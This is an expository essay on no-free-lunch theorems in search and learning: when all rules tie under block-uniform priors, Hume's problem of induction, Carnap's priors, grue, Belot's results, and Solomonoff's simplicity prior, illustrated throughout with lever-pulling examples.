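A popular form of the claim is Yudkowsky's remark in *Could Anything Be Right?* that "in a maxentropy universe, no plan is better on average than any other". Entropy here measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the uniform prior has the most entropy of any prior over a given finite set of worlds. The remark is correct if the set contains every way of assigning an outcome to each act at each time, but it can fail for other sets. Dora's four worlds had equal weight, and so the maximum entropy for four worlds, yet her plan averaged 3/4 a round against 1/2 for random action.

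The phrase "outcomes are unrelated" describes a way of averaging over possible universes, though it can also be misread as describing a particular universe in which planning fails. Ann and Bob tie on average, but if the actual payoffs are 1, 1 and 0, Ann's second pull pays 1 and Bob's pays 0.

We therefore cannot infer from the theorem how well any rule does in the actual world. In their early report, Wolpert and Macready wrote that all functions are equally likely if we know nothing about the function, a step that needs the further principle discussed above. But in their 1997 paper they say that the problems practitioners face certainly do not have a uniform prior, and that they chose that prior for theoretical reasons. Wolpert later denied that the theorems are an argument for a uniform distribution, and called it a tool for proving results about distributions that are not uniform.

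The tool is useful because it separates what a rule does from the world in which an agent uses it. If all functions are equally probable, every algorithm has the same expected performance, so an algorithm has an advantage only if it does well on the functions that are more likely to arise. Wolpert's example is the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it, and he presumes that their algorithms now suit the kinds of route-finding problem that interest them.

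## How much structure is enough, and why it must be known

Unequal weights do not always make one rule better than another, as with the three levers that each pay with probability one tenth. Between 2001 and 2004, computer scientists worked out exactly which priors make all rules tie.

### The exact boundary

A world's histogram is a count of how many acts have each payoff. In the three-lever game, the number of levers that pay determines the histogram. One world has no paying lever, three worlds have one, three have two, and one has three. Two worlds have the same histogram if and only if we can turn one into the other by shuffling payoffs among the acts. A set of worlds is closed under permutation if every shuffle of a world in the set is also in the set. The three worlds with exactly one paying lever form a closed set, but no two of them do.

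As noted above, closure is the exact condition for a tie when the worlds in a set are equally likely. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved this in 2001. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extended the result to unequal weights. All rules tie, on every measure of performance, if and only if the prior is block uniform:

if worlds f and g have the same histogram, then P(f) = P(g).

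Worlds with different histograms can have any weights. For example, all rules tie under a prior that gives 0.7 to the world in which no lever pays, 0.08 to each world with one paying lever, 0.02 to each world with two, and 0 to the world in which all three pay.

Relabeling the acts must make no difference. If someone swapped the labels on the levers, a player with a block-uniform prior would have no reason to change her bets. Statisticians call such a prior exchangeable.

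A player who has turned over thirty cards from a shuffled deck without finding an ace knows that all four aces are among the remaining 22. Her chance of finding one on the next turn has risen from 1 in 13 to 2 in 11, but it is the same for every face-down card, so she still has no reason to turn over one instead of another. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) argues that the same is true of search, where even exact knowledge of how many untried points have each value is useless if every arrangement of those values is equally likely.

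Streeter's *Two Broad Classes of Functions* (2003) gives an equivalent condition that explains why block uniformity is sufficient. Whatever the agent has seen, all untried acts must be equally likely to yield any given payoff. The agent's choice then has no effect on the probabilities for the next payoff or any later one.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose a prior breaks it by giving a weight of 0.3 to the world with payoffs 1, 1, 0 and a weight of 0.1 to the world with payoffs 1, 0, 1. One player always pulls the levers in the order 1, 2, 3, and another in the order 1, 3, 2. The first player gets the record "1, 1, 0" only in the first world, and the second player gets it only in the second. Their chances of getting it are 0.3 and 0.1, so they do not tie on every measure. Igel and Toussaint's proof applies the same argument to any two worlds with the same histogram but different weights.

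Block uniformity is a demanding assumption. It treats every pair of acts alike, so similar acts are no more likely to have similar payoffs than dissimilar ones. Streeter's example comes from genetic algorithms, which search by mutating and recombining strings of code called chromosomes. Suppose a searcher samples 1,000 chromosomes from each of two families, and the average fitness is 0.7 in the first sample and 0.3 in the second. She must bet on which family's next member will be fitter. With a block-uniform prior, she would regard the difference so far as an extreme coincidence and have no preference. Streeter argues that anyone who rejects block uniformity has grounds for ignoring the theorem.

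The boundary is exact for rules that never repeat an act and can try the acts in any order. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that rules that revisit points break the condition. A gambler who pulls one lever a day can't choose any order she likes, because she can't pull Tuesday's levers on Monday. Suppose every lever pays with probability 0.9 on Monday and 0.1 on Tuesday, with all payoffs independent. This prior is not block uniform, since a payoff is likelier on Monday than on Tuesday, but every rule still has an expected total of one payoff over the two days. All her rules tie if, given what she has seen, the levers available on any given day have the same prospects. Dora's lasting levers fail this test, because after a win on the left lever she knows that it will pay again, while the right lever has only an even chance.

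### How rarely the condition holds exactly

With eight levers that each pay 0 or 1, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible worlds and nine histograms, from no paying levers to eight. A set that is closed under permutation contains either all the worlds with a given histogram or none of them. Each of the nine histograms can be included or left out, so there are 2⁹ = 512 closed sets, or 511 without the empty one. In total, there are 2²⁵⁶ − 1 non-empty sets of worlds, about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷.

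This agrees with the general formula that Igel and Toussaint prove in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. For n acts and k payoffs, the number of non-empty closed sets is

2^C(n + k − 1, n) − 1,

where C(n + k − 1, n) is the number of histograms. For n = 8 and k = 2, it is C(9, 8) = 9. The closed sets are thus a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵ of the total. (The paper's text puts this fraction far below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which doesn't fit its own formula.) Igel and Toussaint add in their 2004 paper that a prior chosen at random has probability zero of being block uniform. The picture is similar for acts that vary continuously, such as the settings of a dial. Alabert and colleagues found that, given one technical condition, ties survive there only if the payoff is the same everywhere or the problem is in effect a discrete one.

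I doubt these counts should reassure anyone much, because people don't choose their priors at random. Exact fairness also has probability zero among all possible biases of a coin, but a person who knows nothing that distinguishes heads from tails has a reason to treat them alike. Similarly, a player who can't tell the levers apart has a reason to adopt a block-uniform prior, however few such priors there are.

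### Broken ties that help nobody

A prior that is not block uniform may not help an agent get what she wants. Igel and Toussaint write that breaking the condition ensures only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". To prove that two rules can perform differently, they use a score that gives a point for one exact record of payoffs and nothing for any other, and few people would care about such a score.

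Suppose one lever always pays $1, and another pays $0 or $2 with equal probability. The player knows which is which and can pull once. Her prior is not block uniform, since swapping the levers would produce a world she has ruled out. If she needs at least $1 for the bus home, she should pull the first lever. But both levers have an expected payoff of $1, so if she wants to maximize expected payoff, she can do no better than choose at random.

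*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* discusses Griffiths and Orponen's finding that all rules can tie even on some sets that are not closed under permutation, if all we care about is the highest value among the first few tries. The same paper proves that whenever a set is not closed under permutation, there is some measure on which a rule that fixes its order of acts in advance has an advantage. But on a particular measure, such as the number of tries needed to find the best act, all fixed-order rules may tie, and only a rule that responds to results can gain.

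Even a rule that is excellent in one world will fail in a great many similar ones. Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved this "almost no free lunch" theorem in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001). Jansen's lecture slides *CS4618 Artificial Intelligence I* (2012) sketch the proof, which places the best outcome where the rule is unlikely to search.

Suppose a rule quickly finds the best of 2³⁰ acts, about a billion, in some world. We can divide the acts into 2²⁰ blocks of 1,024. In its first 1,024 tries, the rule can enter at most 1,024 of these million or so blocks, so there is at least one block that it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of entering. We can make a new world by putting a jackpot in that block, higher than any payoff in the original world, and changing the block's other payoffs in any way. Until the rule enters the block, it gets the same results as in the original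 world and makes the same choices, so it has at least a 99.9% chance of missing the jackpot in those 1,024 tries. Even if the block's other payoffs can only be 0 or 1, there are at least 2¹⁰²³ such worlds, and exponentially many of them are only slightly more complex than the original.

Random search would almost certainly miss the jackpot too, and a sensible prior might give these worlds little weight, so the theorem doesn't show that the rule is useless on average. But the altered worlds differ from the original in only about a millionth of the acts. Droste, Jansen and Wegener conclude that search methods can succeed only on functions "giving the right hints".

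### What smoothness buys

Igel and Toussaint give a better reason than counting to think that block uniformity fails in practice. Acts often have neighbors, such as two doses of a drug that differ by a milligram. If we know that the best act is never next to the worst, then the set of worlds we think possible is not closed under permutation, because some shuffle of the payoffs would put the two side by side. The same is true if we know that a landscape has fewer separate valleys than the maximum possible.

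Jiang and Chen (2011), in *Free lunches on the discrete Lipschitz class*, show how much an agent can gain from an assumption of this kind. They consider functions whose value changes by no more than a fixed amount, K, between neighboring points. This is a discrete version of the Lipschitz condition, which limits how steep a function can be. If K is smaller than the full range of values, all rules perform equally well over this set only when every point is a neighbor of every other.

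The subthreshold-seeker is a search method that looks for low values. It tries points at random until it finds one at or below a chosen threshold, and then tries that point's neighbors. If any of these are at or below the threshold, it tries their neighbors too. When it runs out of neighbors to try, it returns to picking points at random.

Suppose a value of 50 or less counts as good, K is 10 and the threshold is 40. Every neighbor of a point at or below 40 has a value of at most 50 and is therefore good, whereas a random point may not be. Jiang and Chen prove that if the threshold is at least K below the cutoff for a good value, the method finds on average at least as many good points as random search. It finds strictly more on average if some point is at or below the threshold and some other point isn't good. This holds for every function in the set, so someone sure that the world is this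 smooth needs no further prior to expect the method to do at least as well as random search.

The theorem concerns the number of good points found. To measure how long the method takes to find the lowest point, Jiang and Chen tested it on 2,050 functions drawn at random from the set. Each had 10,000 points in a line, and neighboring values differed by at most 100, which is one percent of the range. The method wasn't given the distribution of values, so it sampled 100 points and set the threshold one standard deviation below their mean. It found the minimum after 918 tries on average, compared with 4,972 for random search, and was more than 20% faster on every function. With the true median as the threshold, it needed about 2,038 tries.

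The searcher must also know which points are neighbors. If someone scrambles the points' labels, with every scrambling equally likely, the landscape is as smooth as before, but the searcher can no longer use that smoothness. Worlds with the same histogram of values now have the same probability, so all search rules again do equally well on average.

### Structure that exists but is unknown

Wolpert and Macready (1997) accepted that most problems have some structure, but argued that this alone is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. In their view, the person choosing an algorithm must know what the structure is and choose accordingly.

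In a simple example, an agent has seen the payoff of act 1, X₁, and must choose between acts 2 and 3. Each act's payoff follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Act 2's payoff has correlation ρ with act 1's, and act 3's payoff is independent of both. The agent takes act 2 if X₁ is above average and act 3 otherwise.

If act 1 paid x, the expected payoff of act 2 is ρx. Act 1 pays above average half the time, and its payoff in those cases averages √(2/π), about 0.80. Act 3 always has an expected payoff of 0. The rule's expected payoff is therefore

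½ · ρ · √(2/π) + ½ · 0 = ρ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40ρ.

Choosing at random between acts 2 and 3 has an expected payoff of 0, so with a correlation of 0.5 the rule gains about 0.20. Always taking act 2, or always taking act 3, gains nothing over random choice, so the rule's advantage comes entirely from responding to act 1's payoff.

Now suppose the agent knows how strong the correlation is but not its direction. A farmer might know that two crops respond to the same weather without knowing whether they thrive in the same years or in opposite ones. If the correlation is negative, the rule loses as much as it would otherwise have gained. If the agent thinks it is positive with probability q, and ρ now stands for its strength, the expected gain is

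(2q − 1) · 0.40ρ.

For a correlation of strength 0.5, the gain is about 0.16 if q is 0.9 and 0.04 if q is 0.6. At q = 1/2 the gain is zero, and no other rule does better, because the expected payoff of act 2 is then 0 whatever act 1 paid. The agent knows exactly how strongly the two acts are linked but has no reason to expect more from one choice than from the other.

The direction of the correlation matters less to an agent who cares about risk. With a correlation of strength 0.5 and q = 1/2, the variance of act 2's payoff is 0.75 if act 1's payoff was exactly average and 1.75 if it was 2. The variance of act 3's payoff is always 1. A cautious agent would therefore prefer act 2 in the first case and act 3 in the second, even though all rules have the same expected payoff.

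Wolpert and Macready's claim is about reasons for choosing a rule, so an agent that doesn't know the structure can still succeed. If the correlation is 0.5, the rule gains 0.20 on average whether or not anyone knows the correlation. They say such success depends on a "fortuitous matching" between algorithm and problem. They also require more than they need to when they ask that the structure be "known", since an agent that thinks one direction is slightly more likely than the other already has some reason to act on that belief.

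Their general argument averages over priors instead of worlds. A rule's expected payoff under an equal mixture of two priors is halfway between its expected payoffs under each. If we average over every possible prior with equal weight, the mixture is the uniform prior, and all rules tie. Most of these priors contain a lot of structure, but those that favor a rule are offset by others that disfavor it. Like the argument for equal weights over worlds, this one needs a further principle to justify giving the priors equal weight when we have no view about them.

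### Performance as alignment

Wolpert and Macready also explain geometrically why a rule suits some priors and not others. A rule's expected payoff is the inner product of two lists: its payoffs in each possible world and the prior weights of those worlds. For a given set of payoffs, the expected payoff is largest when the highest payoffs fall in the worlds with the most weight.

In the three-lever game, we can treat Ann's and Bob's columns in the earlier table as two arrows in an eight-dimensional space, with one dimension for each world. The uniform prior lies along the diagonal, and both arrows are at 45 degrees to it, so Ann and Bob tie.

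A different prior can favor one rule over the other. Suppose levers 1 and 2 always pay or fail together, lever 3 does the opposite, and lever 1 is equally likely to pay or fail. Then Ann's second pull always pays and Bob's never does. If lever 3 matches lever 1 and lever 2 does the opposite, Bob's second pull always pays and Ann's never does. A player who thinks these two arrangements are equally likely expects 1/2 from either rule, as she would if the levers were unrelated.

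Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, prove that no search method can be biased towards every target. They define a method's bias towards a target as its chance of hitting that target on a given try minus the chance from picking uniformly at random. For any method, the biases towards all targets of the same size add up to zero. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and a method opens door 1 with probability 40% instead of 10%, its chances of opening the other nine must fall by 30 percentage points in total.

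This holds whatever hints the method receives. Most hints are of little use to a method with no bias towards the target. Suppose the target is one point in 1,000 and a method, averaged over a set of possible hints, has no bias towards it. Then at most 0.2% of those hints can give the method a 50% chance of success per try. Unlike the original no-free-lunch theorems, this bound doesn't require a set that is closed under permutation.

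An agent who faces the three correlated acts many times can learn the direction of the correlation from the results if that direction is the same in every round. If acts 1 and 2 have mostly done well together over a hundred rounds, for example, she can be confident that the correlation is positive. But if a new coin toss decides the direction in each round, q is still 1/2 after the hundredth.

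## Why experience alone does not supply the structure

An agent can learn from experience how outcomes are related, but it still has to assume that those relations will continue. The farmer who doesn't know whether her two crops thrive in the same years can keep records of her harvests. Those records help her forecast the next harvest only if the crops go on responding to the weather as they have so far.

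David Hume published the classic statement of this difficulty in 1739. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument with the example of bread. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished people, so they expect the next piece to nourish them too. This inference relies on the principle that cases we haven't observed resemble those we have. Reasoning alone cannot establish the principle, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience cannot establish it either, since anyone who argues from nature's past uniformity to its future uniformity already assumes the principle.

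Any repetition of an act, such as eating the next piece of bread, is itself an untried act. Hume thought that habit carries people from tried acts to untried ones, and may even serve them better than reasoning would. Habit explains why a player returns to a lever that has paid, but it gives her no reason to expect another payoff.

Hume may have been wrong to look for a single principle behind every inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, *The Problem of Induction*, compares two claims about the passengers on a bus: that they are all moving north, and that they were all born on a prime-numbered day of the month. Observing one passenger is enough to establish the first claim, but observing a dozen would do little to support the second. Elliott Sober concludes that every inference needs some assumption, but that they need not all share one. An agent can then support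 each assumption by an earlier inference with its own assumption, so she faces a regress instead of a circle. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than a circle, though Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter. The regress is still a problem for an agent choosing between acts, because wherever she stops, she relies on an assumption that she hasn't learned from experience.

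### Two ways to have no opinion

Suppose a player will pull one lever three times, and each pull pays 1 or 0. She knows nothing else about the lever. She might give equal weight to each of the eight possible sequences of payoffs, which is the uniform prior. Or she might give equal weight to each of the four possible totals and divide each total's weight equally among the sequences that produce it.

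| Total payoff | Number of sequences | Weight of each sequence (equal sequences) | Weight of each sequence (equal totals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied both priors. With equal weight on sequences, the chance of a payoff on the next pull is 1/2 whatever the player has seen. With equal weight on totals, a payoff on the first pull raises the chance of one on the second to 2/3, and a second payoff raises the chance of a third to 3/4. After one payoff and one blank, the chance is 1/2 again. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives 3/8 for this last case, which doesn't follow from these weights.) Carnap rejected the equal-sequences prior as a basis for induction because, he wrote, adopting it amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations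 of the future".

The equal-totals prior yields a simple formula for any number of pulls. After n pulls there are n + 1 possible totals, each with weight 1/(n + 1), and C(n, s) different sequences contain exactly s payoffs. A particular sequence with s payoffs therefore has weight 1/[(n + 1) · C(n, s)]. To get the chance that the next pull pays, we divide the weight of the sequence with a payoff added by the weight of the sequence so far:

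(n + 1) · C(n, s) / [(n + 2) · C(n + 1, s + 1)] = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After nine payoffs in nine pulls, it gives a 10/11 chance that the tenth pull will pay, while the equal-sequences prior still gives 1/2.

Suppose the player also has a second lever that she has never pulled, and she applies Laplace's rule to each lever separately. She gives the familiar lever a 10/11 chance of paying and the new one a 1/2 chance. She therefore expects about 0.91 on the next pull if she stays with the familiar lever, compared with 0.70 if she chooses at random. If she instead gives every sequence of outcomes equal weight, she expects 0.5 either way.

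The equal-sequences prior makes a strong assumption about how often the lever pays, even though both priors look like ignorance. Over 100 pulls, it gives a 96% chance that the lever will pay between 40 and 60 times, while the equal-totals prior gives this a 21% chance. Under the equal-sequences prior, an endless series of pulls is certain to pay exactly half the time in the long run and to produce a sequence that no computer program could generate. Gerhard Schurz, who defends induction using the track records of rival methods, concludes that people who adopt this prior are strongly biased against induction.

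Laplace justified equal weights by the principle of indifference, the principle of treating possibilities as equally probable if we have no reason to favor any of them. As Henderson explains, the principle can give conflicting answers when the possibilities can be divided up in more than one way, as they can here. Michael Huemer has proposed applying it to whatever is explanatorily most basic. For a lever, that might favor Laplace's rule, because the machine's chance of paying explains the sequence of payoffs. But this helps only a player who already thinks that the machine has a stable chance of paying.

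A player who starts with some confidence in both priors can use experience to compare them. Nine payoffs in a row had a probability of 1/10 under the equal-totals prior and 1/512 under the equal-sequences prior, so a player who began with equal confidence in the two should now be 98% confident in the equal-totals prior.

But other priors fit the record just as well. A "reversing" prior, for example, agrees with Laplace's rule for the first nine pulls and then swaps the probabilities of payoff and failure, so that after nine payoffs the tenth pull has a 10/11 chance of failing. Both priors assign nine straight payoffs a probability of 1/10, so the record gives no reason to prefer either. If the player began with equal confidence in both, the chance of a payoff on the tenth pull is halfway between 10/11 and 1/11, which is 1/2. She can expect a payoff only if she gave the reversing prior less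 weight before the first pull.

Some philosophers, including David Armstrong and John Foster, answer that a stable law is the best explanation of a regular record. But a law that holds only for the first nine pulls would also explain nine payoffs. Foster replies that a law restricted to one period is "more mysterious" than one that always holds. Many people would agree, but preferring simpler laws means giving some worlds more weight than others before the evidence comes in.

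Donald Williams offered a different answer in 1947. Most large samples must, by arithmetic, closely resemble the population they come from, so he argued that a sample we have observed very probably does too. Suppose a machine has recorded 1,000 pulls, every sequence of payoffs and failures is equally likely, and the player will look at 100 pulls chosen at random. Before she looks, there is about a 96% chance that the proportion of payoffs in her sample will be within ten percentage points of the proportion in the whole record. She looks and finds 90 payoffs. Each of the other 900 pulls still has an even chance of having paid, so she should expect 540 payoffs in all, or 54%, far below the 90% in her sample. Ian Hacking made the general point that a method can usually be right without being credible every time someone uses it.

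### Exchangeability, and which acts count as alike

The reversing prior treats the tenth pull differently from the rest. A player can exclude such priors by assuming that repeated pulls of one lever are exchangeable, so that the order of results doesn't matter.

Henderson suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to formalize Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past. But exchangeability is not enough for learning, because the equal-sequences prior is exchangeable too. Bruno de Finetti proved that if an agent's prior over an endless series of pulls is exchangeable, she forecasts as if the lever had a fixed chance of paying, which she may not know, and the pulls were otherwise independent. If she spreads her confidence evenly over all the possible chances, her forecasts follow Laplace's rule. Giving equal weight to every sequence amounts to being certain that the chance is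 1/2, so past pulls do not change her forecasts.

She must also decide how quickly to learn. Carnap described a whole family of rules, which for two possible results give the next pull a chance of

(s + k)/(n + 2k)

of paying, for some positive number k. Laplace's rule is the case k = 1. After nine payoffs in nine pulls, a player with k = 100 puts the chance of another at only 0.52. If someone offered both players a certain 0.60 in place of the next pull, she would take it, and a follower of Laplace would refuse. They have seen the same nine payoffs.

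This is consistent with the earlier result that all rules tie under an exchangeable prior, because the outcome depends on which acts the player treats as interchangeable. If she treats every pull of either lever as interchangeable with every other, nine payoffs from the left lever raise the chance of a payoff to 10/11 for both levers, and she has no reason to prefer either. She gains only if she treats pulls of the left lever as interchangeable with one another but not with pulls of the right, which statisticians call partial exchangeability. An agent therefore has to sort acts into kinds before she can learn which are better.

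Nelson Goodman argued in 1954 that the same past observations can be classified in ways that support conflicting predictions. He defined "grue" to apply to things that are examined before a certain date and found to be green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is grue as well as green, but if we expect later emeralds to be grue, we expect them to be blue. The same problem arises with the lever. Call a pull "hot" if it is one of the first nine and pays, or if it comes later and fails. All nine pulls so far have been hot, so Laplace's rule gives a 10/11 chance that the tenth will be hot, which means that it will fail.

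Someone who had grown up with "hot" and "cold" would have to define "pays" as hot for the first nine pulls and cold afterwards. They could object that this definition mentions the number of the pull, just as someone used to "pays" could object to the definition of "hot".

The problem also arises without dates or numbered pulls. *Limitations*, a page from artint.info's online textbook, describes eight cases by three yes-or-no features, x, y and z. It then describes them by three other features: a holds if an odd number of x, y and z hold, b holds if exactly one of x and y holds, and c holds if exactly one of y and z holds. The case in which x, y and z all hold and the case in which none of them holds differ in all three original features, but only in a among the new ones. The original description is no more basic, since y holds exactly when an odd number of a, b and c hold.

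If the eight cases are levers, a player who expects similar levers to have similar payoffs will therefore choose differently depending on her vocabulary. The textbook's answer is that languages have evolved to be useful, so we needn't be suspicious of the similarities they pick out. This is reasonable, but it assumes that what has been useful in the past will continue to be useful.

### Prediction from examples

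The no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning concern labeling new cases after studying labeled examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. She may like or dislike each of the other two, which gives four possibilities. Whatever she predicts, she will make no errors in one of the four, one error in two, and two errors in the last.

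Theorem 5 of *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* covers any finite number of cases and labels. Under the uniform prior, every rule's expected proportion of errors on unseen cases is

(|Y| − 1)/|Y|,

where |Y| is the number of possible labels. This follows at once from the point made earlier that past data don't change the probabilities for an unseen case under this prior, so any guess has a 1/|Y| chance of being right. A program that reads handwritten letters from a 26-letter alphabet would get 25 out of every 26 unseen images wrong on average, however many it had studied.

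Wolpert had proved a more general version in 1996, in which the same case need not always have the same label. He later applied it to choosing methods by their results, comparing a scientist who tests her favorite algorithms on held-out data and uses the one that does best with another who uses the one that does worst. Both are in effect following a rule that leads from data to predictions, so the theorem applies to both, and there is no a priori reason to prefer the first scientist's predictions. Anyone who adopts a decision procedure because of its past results faces the same difficulty.

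The tie depends on how we count errors. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, a guess can be any number from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the truth. The penalty for guessing 1/2 is then always 1/4, while the penalty for guessing 0 or 1 is 1/2 on average. Rules no longer tie under the uniform prior, but the best one is to guess 1/2 every time, whatever the examples are.

### Justification relative to a model

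Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that these theorems do not undermine the methods people actually use. The theorems concern rules whose only input is data. Many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, which expresses her assumptions about the problem.

One such method is empirical risk minimization. The user provides a list of candidate rules, and the method picks whichever made the fewest errors on the examples. If the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same unchanging source, the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

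√(ln N / 2n),

where N is the number of candidates and n is the number of examples. With 1,000 of each, this is about six percentage points. The bound holds whatever the source is. Under the same conditions, a method that picks the candidate with the most errors ends up equally close to the worst rule on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an aberration to say that the two methods are equally justified.

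This guarantee is consistent with the theorems, because the best rule on a list may still be bad. Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of case, and a coin toss decides the label of each. The best of 1,000 unrelated candidate rules will typically be wrong about 49.8% of the time, so finding it gains almost nothing over guessing.

A gambler's model might be that each lever has its own fixed chance of paying. She can then prove that favoring the lever with the better record is a better policy than favoring the one with the worse record. If her model is instead that payoffs reverse after every round, she can prove that it is better to avoid a lever that has just paid. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply does not overturn the original conclusion, which is only about agents who assume no link between outcomes. They refute the stronger claim that a person who learns from results is never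 better justified than one who does the reverse, because the learner is better justified relative to her model.

A similar argument applies to agents who use a prior. If the prior expresses what an agent really believes, she must expect the policy that maximizes expected payoff under it to do at least as well as any other. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes the "Bayesian establishment view", which holds that induction has only this conditional justification and that the prior has no absolute justification. He notes that de Canson, among others, criticizes this view.

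The model needs support as well, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this threatens an endless regress. They conclude that the question of whether a learning method's conclusions are justified without qualification reduces to Hume's problem. Wolpert thinks that people who use an algorithm must show that the true prior favors it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must first justify the uniform prior, or the use of any prior over learning problems. The argument about choice requires only that a rule with no input except data must have a bias, which both sides accept.

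Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply works best for a statistician who can write down her model. A diner who returns to a restaurant out of habit, or an animal that goes back to where it found food, has not supplied a model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that when the assumption is built into the rule like this, we can still identify the bias and ask what justifies it. They add that method and model are also hard to separate in deep neural networks.

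### Learners who face an endless sequence

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) shows, without assigning weights to worlds, that no learner can avoid the problem. The results so far average over worlds, which could hide the success of a very clever learner. Belot's learner watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, guesses each entry before seeing it, and succeeds if all her guesses are right from some point on.

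Any rule for guessing the next term of a sequence will eventually stop making mistakes on infinitely many sequences, but on incomparably more it never will. For each finite record of past terms, there is only one continuation on which the rule makes no further mistakes, because every later term must match the rule's guess. We can number the finite records 1, 2, 3 and so on, so we can also number the sequences on which the rule succeeds, but there are too many infinite sequences to number them all.

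Belot then relaxes the standard and lets the learner make mistakes forever, as long as their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. Each rule now succeeds on as many sequences as it fails on, but the successes are still rare in a sense that mathematicians call "meagre". This can be illustrated by a game in which two players take turns adding entries to a string. The first wants the endless result to be a sequence that the rule learns, but the second can always prevent this. At each turn, she adds as many entries as the string already has, all chosen so that the rule guesses them wrongly. If the string has 1,000 entries, she adds 1,000 more, which brings the rule's error rate to at least half.

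Each rule has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite guess and succeeds only where the original fails. Each rule also has a better rival, which succeeds on every sequence where the original does and on some others. Unlike under the uniform prior, where the rules tie, some rules here are better than others, but none is best.

Learners who forecast probabilities face a similar problem. If a lever has a fixed chance of paying, forecasts from Laplace's rule converge on that chance, whatever it is. If the lever pays on every other pull, the forecasts converge on 1/2, even though the pattern determines whether each pull pays. Belot proves that the sources any one forecaster can learn form a meagre set, which is small in the topological sense.

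Assuming that a computer program generated the sequence doesn't help. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that Hilary Putnam made against Carnap in 1963. For any forecasting rule that a computer can follow, a program can calculate the rule's forecast at each step and choose a next entry to which the rule gives a probability of at most one half. The rule's forecasts for this sequence never converge on the right answers. The argument does not apply to a universal prior that covers all computable sequences, but only because no computer can calculate that prior's forecasts exactly.

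For any prior over endless sequences, some meagre set has all of the probability. An agent may therefore be certain that she faces one of the sequences her rule can learn, even though those sequences are incomparably rare in Belot's sense. Belot concludes that adopting an approach to learning means making "a bet about what the world is like".

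## What a simplicity prior gains for prediction and for action

The most common assumption is that the world is simple. A player who gives simple worlds more weight than complicated ones can expect a tenth payoff after nine in a row, because "the lever always pays" is a shorter description than "the lever pays nine times and then stops". Ray Solomonoff developed this idea into a general theory of prediction in the 1960s, measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs. Marcus Hutter later extended the theory to action, where a simplicity prior guarantees much less.

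### From programs to weights

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print "1" a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself.

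The same measure applies to worlds. Suppose there are 1,000 acts, each with a payoff of 0 or 1. A program can always produce the table of payoffs by listing it, which takes about 1,000 bits. There are 2^1000 tables but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a complexity below 990 bits. The uniform prior therefore puts nearly all its weight on tables with almost no pattern that a program could exploit.

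A program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If one program were the beginning of another, the same tosses could count as both, and the weights might add up to more than 1. The computer therefore accepts only programs from a prefix code, a set of strings in which no string is the beginning of another. For example, 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

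The universal prior gives each world a weight proportional to the chance that coin tosses will write a program for it:

P(w) = c · Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The sum runs over all programs p that produce w. The constant c makes the weights add up to 1, and is needed because some programs run forever without producing a world. The shortest program for w contributes 2^−K(w), and the other programs raise the total by no more than a constant factor, so many papers define the prior as 2^−K(w) times a constant.

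This prior favors the lever that always pays over the lever that fails after nine pulls. If the instruction to stop after the ninth pull adds 10 bits to the program, the lever that always pays starts with about 1,000 times the weight of the other. Nine payoffs leave this ratio unchanged, since both programs predict them. A player who considers only these two possibilities is then about 99.9% confident of a tenth payoff.

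### Equal weight on programs

The coin gives all programs of the same length the same probability, so the universal prior is still a kind of indifference. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter defend it on this ground, arguing that if some unknown program generated the world, it is more natural to spread weight evenly over programs than over the tables they might produce. Their argument fits Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference to whatever is explanatorily most basic, because the program explains the table.

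A second argument applies when there are infinitely many possible worlds. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that these can't all get equal weight, so some must get more than others. This doesn't settle which worlds should get more, but in any list of all of them, the weights must approach zero.

The universal prior also rules out very little, because it gives some weight to every computable world, however long its program. Unlike the uniform prior, it gives every world at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other computable prior gives it. The fraction depends on the other prior but not on the world.

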